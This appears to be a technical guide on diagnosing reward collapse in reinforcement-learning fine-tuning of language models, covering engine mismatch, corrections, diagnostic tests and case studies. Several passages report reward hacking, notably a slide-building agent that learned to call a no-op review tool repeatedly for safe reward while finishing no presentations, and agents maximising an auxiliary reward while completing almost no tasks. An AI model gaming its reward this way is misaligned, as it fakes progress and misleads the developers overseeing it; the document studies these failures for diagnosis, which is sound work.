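Calibrated importance sampling, the researchers' own method, had the highest average for all three models. It uses a lower maximum weight for likely tokens. If the engines disagree about a token's odds by a factor of 2, the weight is 1.99 when $p = 0.01$ but only 1.01 when $p = 0.99$, so a fixed maximum of 2 would miss large disagreements about likely tokens. The calibrated maximum is $1 + 2.3(1-p)$, or 3.07 at $p = 0.1$ and 1.23 at $p = 0.9$, with a small adjustment when $p$ is very close to 1.

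Many differences in the table are within the variation between seeds, especially for the two stronger models. All three models improved even when trained without a correction, so the comparison is better evidence about final accuracy than about preventing collapse. A badly chosen limit can do more harm than the mismatch. When the fixed maximum was 1.13 instead of 2, Qwen1.5-MoE's average fell to 8.9%, far below its level before training.

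GSPO, which uses the whole-response ratio described earlier, did well on two of the models but gave no improvement on the third. Because that ratio is an average, it can hide the isolated gaps that *LongCat-Next* describes. Meituan's team found that truncating and masking weights delayed the entropy explosion by only a few steps, so they discarded any response in which a single token's probability differed between sampling and training by more than a set amount. They combined this with a filter for unusually high entropy.

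### Higher precision and pruning

Other remedies reduce the mismatch itself. Using FP16 instead of BF16 makes rounding errors about eight times smaller because FP16 keeps three more binary digits, but FP16 covers a narrower range of values. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* cites two studies in which FP16 made training more stable, but in the table above it gained at most 0.3 points over no correction. Higher precision alone does not guarantee that the engines agree. For mixture-of-experts models, routing replay makes the training engine use the experts that the sampling engine chose. This removes disagreements about routing but requires the sampling engine to record its choices.

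Li and colleagues remove the least likely tokens, where the mismatch can be largest. At each position, both engines exclude every token whose probability is less than about 2.3 millionths of the most likely token's, then rescale the remaining probabilities. The small chance of sampling such a token adds up over a long response. If their combined probability is one in 100,000 at each position, about 15% of 16,000-token responses would contain at least one without the cutoff.

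The paper tested pruning on Qwen3-14B-Base with checked mathematics answers. Without a correction, the divergence between the engines rose sharply early on and training collapsed. With pruning, the divergence stayed stable. Pruning combined with masked weights gave the best result on AIME 2025, a relative improvement of 26.55% over the uncorrected run's highest score, though this comes from a single model. The paper also gives 0.2 as the threshold for the rival methods' weights. Most weights are close to 1, so this threshold, if taken literally, would limit or discard almost every token. It's therefore unclear how fair the comparison was.

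Both engines have to prune in the same way, or their distributions will differ again, as with top-k sampling.

### A numerical fault or an optimisation problem

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the mismatch grows because of how training changes the weights, rather than being a fixed numerical error. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with one update per batch and a constant learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The gap between the engines grew sharply around step 300, just as validation accuracy collapsed. Truncated token-level importance weights prevented the collapse. The other importance weights they tried only delayed it, and most of those runs eventually collapsed further than the uncorrected run.

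Lowering the learning rate to $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch small, even though the engines, kernels and number format stayed the same. A purely static rounding error should not depend on the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that large updates move the weights into regions where small numerical errors have larger effects, but they leave the question open.

A low learning rate throughout would slow early training, so they propose lowering it when responses suddenly grow longer. In their runs, the average length rose from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100. They prove an upper limit on the gradient error that grows with the square of the length, so tripling the length raises the limit ninefold, though the actual error may grow more slowly.

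Their schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. For the four-billion-parameter model, responses lengthened around step 110. Halving the rate every 125 or 204 steps kept training stable, but halving it every 250 steps only delayed the collapse. For the eight-billion-parameter model, responses lengthened around step 90, and halving the rate every 160 steps worked best. Based on these two models, the researchers recommend setting the interval to 1.8 times the step at which responses lengthen. The schedule also stabilised a run that had collapsed with FP16, and it improved accuracy when they added it to truncated weights.

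Their theoretical argument for a lower learning rate is incomplete. Halving the rate halves the expected progress per step but cuts the harm from random noise to a quarter, so it helps when noise is the main problem. However, it only halves the effect of a consistent bias, such as the one in the zero-mismatch study. If that bias outweighs the useful part of the gradient, a lower rate slows the policy's deterioration but doesn't stop it.

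The zero-mismatch runs support the numerical explanation, because matching the engines prevented the collapse without a change to the optimiser. Training also collapsed with FP16, but this is weak evidence against the explanation, since FP16 reduces rounding errors but doesn't remove them. Yu and colleagues treat better precision, routing replay and learning-rate decay as remedies for different mechanisms, and their results don't contradict those of Zhang and colleagues.

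The two explanations are compatible. There would be no mismatch without a numerical difference, but the path training takes can determine how large the mismatch becomes. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly separates the part of the mismatch that changes with the training engine's weights from the part that stays fixed. Running VeXact in Zhang and colleagues' setup, with the learning rate held at $10^{-6}$, would test the claim more directly. If reward still collapsed near step 300, the mismatch could not be the cause. If it didn't, learning-rate decay would appear to work by keeping a numerical fault small.

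### What changes with a learned reward model

These text experiments used verifiable rewards, but an RLHF run with separate engines has the same fault. The engines assign a token different probabilities before the response is scored, and the resulting error multiplies the advantage whether the reward comes from a checker or a reward model. *LongCat-Next* used learned reward models for image generation, but its account of mismatch concerns image understanding, so it doesn't provide evidence of mismatch with learned rewards.

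These studies don't test how often the fault causes a collapse in RLHF. Chat responses are often much shorter than mathematical reasoning, and at a consistent gap of 0.002 per token, a 200-token response has a sequence ratio of only 1.5. RLHF also usually keeps a KL penalty, which Zhang and colleagues switched off. The penalty might keep the weights away from regions with large mismatch, but the mismatch makes the usual estimate of drift too low, which weakens the penalty's feedback.

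The reward curve may also look different with a learned reward model. An answer checker gives garbled text no reward, so damage to the policy soon lowers the mean. A learned reward model can score such text highly, as in the failed summarisation runs, so mean reward could keep rising while mismatch damages the responses. Repeating the comparison between vLLM and VeXact with a learned reward model, and having people judge the responses, would show whether this happens.

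## How to tell the causes apart

Several causes can produce the same reward curve, so finding the right one requires combining measurements. The table gives the usual pattern for each cause. Entries marked (E) are based on experiments and those marked (P) on practitioners' reports. Unmarked entries follow from the mathematics or how the training code works, and a dash means there is no reliable pattern.

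| Cause | Score | KL to reference | Reward variance | Entropy | Length and truncation | Gradient norm and ratio | Judged quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts too hard | Flat and low (E) | – | Near zero from the start (E) | – | – | Small gradient | Flat |
| Prompts already solved | Near its ceiling | Steady | Near zero | Often low | – | Small gradient | High |
| Entropy collapse | Rises, then stalls (E) | Spikes (P) | Falls (P) | Falls early (E) | – | – | Fewer problems solved in many attempts (E) |
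| KL penalty too strong for the scores | Levels off early (E) | Low and steady | Normal | – | – | – | Little gain |
| Drift that earns no reward | Flat or falling | Rises (E) | – | – | – | – | Flat or falling |
| Reward hacking | Rises (E) | Rises (E) | Can stay high (E) | Falls or rises (E) | Often longer (E) | Gradient may grow (E) | Falls (E) |
| Truncated responses score above finished ones | Rises | – | – | – | Truncation rises | – | Falls |
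| Length limit reached, with an answer checker | Falls suddenly (E) | – | Near zero afterwards (E) | – | Truncation rises (E) | – | Answers unfinished (E) |
| Critic errors in PPO | Falls from the start (E) | – | – | – | Shorter (E) | – | Falls (E) |
| Oversized updates | Falls suddenly (E) | – | – | Rises (E) or falls (P) | – | Extreme ratios (E), gradient spikes (P) | Falls |
| Training-inference mismatch | Rises, then falls (E) | Reads too low | – | Can rise (E) | May grow first (E) | Late gradient spike (E) | Falls (E) |
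| Changed scorer | Jumps | Unchanged at first | May change | Unchanged at first | Unchanged at first | May change | Unchanged at first |

Many of the experimental entries come from a few runs with verifiable rewards, so a run that doesn't match an entry may still have the cause listed there. For example, entropy is an unreliable guide to reward hacking. Perplexity fell during the pattern collapse described earlier. But *Two is better than one* (2026) trains models on signals from their own outputs instead of checked answers. In that work, entropy and response length rose after the policy exploited a reward on its final answers.

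### Tests that change one thing

Some tests can rule out whole groups of causes without another training run. They require saved prompts, responses, scores and token probabilities from early and late batches. The tests that take the least effort come first.

| Test | Cost | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Read the highest- and lowest-scored responses | Minutes | Obvious exploits and parsing errors, if none appear |
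| Rescore saved responses | Minutes | A changed scorer, if the old scores come back |
| Compare sampling and training probabilities at the same weights | One pass over a batch | A large mismatch at that checkpoint, if they agree |
| Sample the starting checkpoint with the current code | A few batches | Changed templates or sampling settings, if the old mean comes back |
| Have an independent judge compare early and late responses | A few hundred comparisons | Hacking as the main effect, if late responses clearly win |
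| Train with a learning rate of zero | 20 to 50 steps | Causes that need no learning, if the curve stays level |
| Restart before the fall with one change | Several partial runs | The suspected cause, if removing it makes no difference |

Rescoring old responses shows whether the scorer has changed, and sampling again from the starting checkpoint shows whether reward has fallen even with the original weights. Suppose a checker's mean reward has fallen from 0.60 to 0.40. Rescoring the first batch gives 0.60 again, so the scorer hasn't changed. But new responses from the starting checkpoint to the same prompts average only 0.41. With 512 independent responses the standard error is about 0.02, so chance can't explain the difference. The fault must lie between the weights and the scorer, for instance in the prompt template or the sampling settings. If the new responses had averaged 0.60, the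 code would not be at fault, and the change in the weights would be the likely cause. A language model used as the scorer may give the same text different scores, and rescoring twice measures this noise.

Developers should compare the sampling and training engines' probabilities at the starting checkpoint and again just before reward falls, because mismatch can grow during training. Verma measured an extreme case, in which the sampling engine used weights compressed to four bits. Before the first policy update, the ratio between the two engines' probabilities was already outside 0.8 to 1.2 for 18.6% of tokens.

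With a learning rate of zero, the run samples, scores and computes gradients as usual, but the weights never change, so mean reward should only fluctuate. If it still falls by 0.1 over 40 steps, learning can't be the cause. The remaining possible causes are the order of the prompts, the filter, the scorer and the code that copies weights to the sampling engine. The test should use the batches on which the original run declined, because flat reward on the first 40 batches wouldn't rule out harder prompts later.

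The comparison should be blind, with the two responses in random order. With 200 comparisons the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so a 53% win rate for the late responses could be due to chance. A clear loss for the late responses shows that the policy has become worse. If the reward score rose over the same period, the most likely cause is reward hacking. If the score also fell, the fault is probably in the updates, the sampling or the length limit.

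Reading responses takes a few minutes and can make the other tests unnecessary. The 20 highest-scored responses may share a feature unrelated to quality, and the 20 lowest-scored may include correct answers that the checker failed to parse. A random sample of 20 shows how common either problem is.

### Faults in the training code

Verma's catalogue of failures includes several software faults that look like learning problems. They come from one practitioner's runs and from bug reports, so they show what to check but not how often each fault occurs.

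| Symptom | Fault | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward never moves | New weights never reach the sampling engine | Compare probabilities after several updates |
| Text turns to gibberish after the first weight transfer | The transfer corrupts the weights | Train with a learning rate of zero |
| Every response gets zero | The reward function returns no value, and the trainer counts this as zero | Score answers known to be correct |
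| All responses to a prompt are the same | The sampling engine has set the temperature to zero | Sample one prompt repeatedly |
| Format errors are common in evaluation but absent in training | The two use different chat templates | Print both prompts in full |
| The policy recites search results | The loss includes text that the policy did not write | Print the tokens that enter the loss |

If new weights never reach the sampling engine, it keeps generating responses from the starting model. The two engines' probabilities therefore agree before training and move apart with every update. Comparing the probabilities only before the run would miss this fault, and so would the test with a learning rate of zero, because that test produces no new weights to copy.

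According to the catalogue, the policy loss is also an unreliable measure of progress. Advantages average zero within a group, so the loss can be near zero whether or not the policy is learning.

### Look-alike pairs

When all the rewards for a group of answers are equal, the checker's log shows whether the answers were all correct or all incorrect. Before concluding that the prompts are too hard, developers should run the known solutions through the checker. If these score zero, the checker is at fault.

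A learned reward model has no known maximum score, but best-of-$n$ sampling can show whether higher reward is still attainable. Suppose the policy's mean score has levelled off at 1.2. Developers sample 16 responses to each of 100 prompts from the starting checkpoint and keep the highest score for each prompt. If these scores average 2.5, the original model could already produce better-scoring responses, and the policy has stalled. If they average 1.0, the policy already scores above this benchmark, though it may still have room to improve. The test measures only the score, so a judge still has to check that the higher-scoring responses are better.

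**Convergence or entropy collapse.** In both cases reward is level, while entropy and reward variance are low. Developers can tell them apart without more training by sampling eight answers per problem from the late policy, using problems that were not in training and that the initial policy solved about half the time. If the late policy's success rate on each problem were still near 0.5, the eight answers would be all correct or all wrong on fewer than 1% of problems. If they are all correct on most problems and all wrong on almost none, the policy has learned something that carries over to new problems. If they are all wrong on many problems, the policy has settled on one answer per problem, whether or not that answer is right.

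**Hacking or improvement.** Score, KL divergence and response length can rise in both cases. A blind comparison of early and late responses usually distinguishes the two, unless the judge shares the reward model's bias. If late responses win 70% of all comparisons but only 50% of those between responses of similar length, the judge may be favoring length, so it is worth checking whether the additional text is useful.

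Testing a collapsed model on other tasks shows how far the damage extends. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compared models before and after they collapsed while training on mathematics without answer labels. Some were rewarded for agreeing with the majority of their own answers, others for being certain. Both groups scored much lower on four mathematics benchmarks after collapsing. On code and general-knowledge benchmarks, the majority-vote models scored about as well as before, while the certainty-trained models got worse. The paper's explanation is that majority voting mainly damaged the final boxed answers and left the reasoning largely intact. A policy with this kind of damage may need only a better reward and a short repair, whereas a general loss of ability is a reason to return to an earlier checkpoint.

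**Drift or mismatch.** Reward can fall, and the gradient may spike, both when the model drifts from the reference model and when the training and sampling engines are mismatched. At a given checkpoint, mismatch makes the two engines assign different probabilities to the same tokens, while ordinary drift does not. To check whether this difference affects the responses, developers can generate a few hundred with the training engine, which is slow but needs no weight updates. If reward recovers, the sampling engine is causing the low scores, but if it stays low, the weights are damaged.

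Even if the weights are damaged, engine mismatch could still be the cause, because it may have damaged them in earlier updates. The only way to test this is to rerun training from a checkpoint saved before the reward fell, with matched engines or with importance weights that correct for the difference. In the zero-mismatch experiment, matching the engines was enough to prevent the collapse.

### Restarting with one change and several seeds

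Restarting a run with one suspected cause removed and everything else unchanged can test that cause directly. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, used this method on language-model agents trained with GRPO in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agents received a large reward for completing a task and a small one based on how well they predicted what they would observe next. They ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks.

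Cutting the prediction reward's coefficient from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 made no difference, and the final success rate was 1% or less in all three runs. In groups where every attempt failed, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancelled the coefficient, as it may have done with the length penalties described earlier. Removing only this division restored the success rate to that of ordinary training. This confirms that GRPO's normalisation can amplify a small reward enough to ruin a run.

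The order of two operations can matter as much. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) trained a small Qwen mathematics model to agree with its own majority answer, with a bonus for exploring. At the same bonus strength, training collapsed with every seed when the code added the bonus after normalising the rewards, but did not collapse when it added the bonus before.

A single restart would be much weaker evidence. The sudden collapse of Gemma 4 E2B, described earlier, did not recur in a rerun with the same model and data seeds, and *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* used the second run for its results. If someone had halved the learning rate between the two runs, the lower rate would have appeared to prevent the collapse.

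Runs with the same seed can still differ, because generation on GPUs isn't fully deterministic. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* started runs from the same weights with the same seed, and their evaluations before the first update were identical on at most 1% of the problems. Each update depends on the sampled responses, so such runs can diverge as early as the first batch. Hardware may matter too. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026), which trained models to predict simulated environments, reports two runs with the same seed on different types of GPU, only one of which collapsed. The comparison doesn't establish whether the GPU type or another difference between the runs was responsible.

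The number of reruns needed depends on how often the unchanged setup fails. If it collapses in a share $q$ of runs, a useless change still gives $n$ clean runs with probability

$$(1-q)^n$$

If each run of the unchanged setup collapses with probability $q$, then $n$ independent runs with an ineffective fix will all survive with probability $(1-q)^n$. Getting this below 5% takes two runs at $q = 0.9$, five at $q = 0.5$ and 14 at $q = 0.2$. Developers rarely know $q$, so they should restart the unchanged setup as often as the modified one. If all three unchanged runs collapse and all three modified runs survive, the probability of that split by chance alone is one in 20, or one in 70 with four of each. If the unchanged runs survive as well, the original fall may have been bad luck, or the restart may have failed to restore something, such as the optimiser's state.

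The confidence-calibration paper also reports repeated collapses, in Llama 3.2 3B under all four reward schemes tried and in Llama 3.1 8B under all eight. A fault in one scheme is therefore unlikely to be the cause, and a few restarts would be enough to test the other explanations. The researchers suspect the training algorithm and a tight limit on response length, but tested neither. They had limited the larger model's gradient norm to 0.01 to rule out excessive gradients. This protects against isolated spikes, but it doesn't rule out an excessive learning rate if the optimiser is Adam, which scales consistently small gradients back up.

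Three Qwen runs in the same paper failed in a different way. The models were being trained to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and their average stated confidence settled near 10 for hundreds of steps while accuracy kept rising. Most reruns did not repeat the problem, but the reruns alone could not suggest a specific cause. One response printed in the paper did. In it, the model explained that the answer came directly from its source and then gave a confidence of 10, so it had probably treated the scale as running from 0 to 10.

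Developers also need to decide in advance what counts as a collapse. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied four definitions to robot-control runs. One run counted as collapsed under a definition that required one evaluation below the threshold, but not under a definition that required two in a row. Evaluations are also noisy. Four evaluations of the same weights gave success rates from 0.55 to 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.0375. The difference between two such evaluations has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so a fall of 0.05 between checkpoints could easily be noise.

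### A rising curve that hid a collapse

In *Learning to Present*, Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to build slide presentations. The model could call 14 tools, such as web search and slide creation. Unparseable output earned −2 and a failed call earned −1, while successful actions were meant to earn a positive reward. Quality in the table is a separate score from 0 to 1 for finished presentations, measured at the step in brackets.

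| Training steps | Mean reward | Lowest and highest reward logged | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | −0.953 | −1.188, −0.750 | – |
| 150–199 | −0.655 | −1.063, −0.250 | 0.724 (step 200) |
| 250–299 | −0.375 | −0.750, −0.063 | 0 (step 300) |
| 350–399 | −0.125 | −0.375, 0.000 | – |
| 500 onwards | −0.08 to −0.13 | −0.375, 0.000 | 0 (step 1,000) |

At step 200, the policy completed 46 of 48 presentations. At step 300 it completed none, although mean reward had risen. By step 1,000 it created no slides and used all 35 turns to call the presentation review tool, a call that always succeeds and changes nothing.

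High reward variance doesn't show that any of the responses are good. Around step 300, it came from what remained of the starting model's behaviour, though Kumar and Arunachalam first took it as a sign of varied behaviour. If every failed call earned −1 and every other call 0, a mean reward of −0.953 would correspond to a standard deviation of 0.21, and a mean of −0.375 to one of 0.48. The standard deviation is greatest when half of the calls fail, so it grows as the policy starts switching to the safe call.

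They blame the collapse on a bonus of 0.01 for every successful call, the missing KL penalty, and groups of only two responses. They did not test any of these separately, but the log provides some evidence.

The bonus of 0.01 per successful call fits the evaluation at step 1,000, where 35 calls earned 0.35, but not the training log. Allowing for rounding, every minimum and maximum in the log is a multiple of 1/16, as an average of 16 rewards of 0, −1 or −2 would be. With the bonus, a batch of 16 successful calls would have averaged 0.010, but the highest value in the log is 0.000. The bonus therefore seems to have been absent from the training reward, so removing it would not have helped. Avoiding penalties was enough to make the review call attractive.

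A weak KL penalty might not have prevented this either. Suppose the starting model chose the review call 5% of the time and its other calls earned −1 on average. At $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy under the penalised objective multiplies the odds of the review call by $e^{20}$, so it would choose that call almost every time. At $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy would choose the review call about 28% of the time. A penalty strong enough to prevent this would also hold back useful changes.

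In a group of two, any difference in reward gives advantages of +1 and −1. A larger group would be more likely to include a rare useful action, but this helps only if the action gets a higher reward than the review call. The highest values in the log give no evidence that it did.

The evidence therefore suggests that the reward favoured doing nothing over taking a risk. Developers could check this in minutes by using the training reward to score a saved review call, a successful slide creation and a failed one. If the successful slide scores no higher than the review call, the reward is at fault. If it scores higher, the next step would be to restart training from step 200 with several seeds for each of four setups: unchanged, with a KL penalty, with larger groups, and with a penalty for calls that change nothing.

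### How much warning the measurements give

Verma reports that most failing runs show falling entropy, shrinking reward variance, sudden rises in KL divergence or gradient norm, and more badly formatted outputs 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. Verma suggests intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps or KL exceeds about 0.5. These figures come from one practitioner's experience, without a count of false alarms. Verma's catalogue also lists typical entropy collapse at steps 20 to 50, which leaves little time for a warning 30 to 100 steps ahead. The thresholds also depend on the task, the response length and whether the logged values are averaged or summed over tokens.

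Wang tested a warning rule on runs that were not used to design it. The rule detected all three collapses, 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance, with at most one false alarm among 11 healthy runs. Because there were so few runs, the detection rate could be as low as 29% and the false-alarm rate as high as 41% (95% confidence intervals). The rule also targets only one mechanism, the amplification of small rewards, so it may miss collapses with other causes.

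A larger comparison gave weaker results. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on 100 failed and 200 healthy training runs. With one false alarm allowed per five healthy runs, the best monitor caught 41% of the failures, with a median lead of 60% of the training budget. Flagging runs at random would have caught 20%. This result excludes a KL threshold as a monitor, because crossing that threshold defined 38 of the failures. The benchmark covers pretraining and supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning, so the rate for RLHF could differ.

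Most alarms from such a monitor would be false if failures were uncommon. Suppose 10 of 100 runs are going to fail. The monitor catches about four of them and also flags 18 of the 90 healthy runs, so fewer than one alarm in five is real. An alarm is a good reason to save a checkpoint and run the tests that need little compute, but not to abandon the run.

Some alarms come no earlier than the failure. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports an attempt to predict when models would start giving harmful answers outside the subject of their training data. Of 24 alarms on runs that crossed the danger threshold, four came before the crossing, 16 at it and four after it. The study used supervised finetuning, but an RLHF monitor that measures the failure itself would have the same limitation.

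In *Stop Summation* (2025), a Qwen2.5-7B run on mathematics showed unusual measurements at step 361 and collapsed at step 365. Wrong answers had been longer and more repetitive than right ones for some time without causing a collapse. The run collapsed when the checker marked many long, repetitive answers as correct, which taught the policy to repeat itself. A plot of repetition among answers marked correct would have been a more specific warning than the average over all answers. But there were only four steps of notice, so the training code would have had to pause the run automatically.
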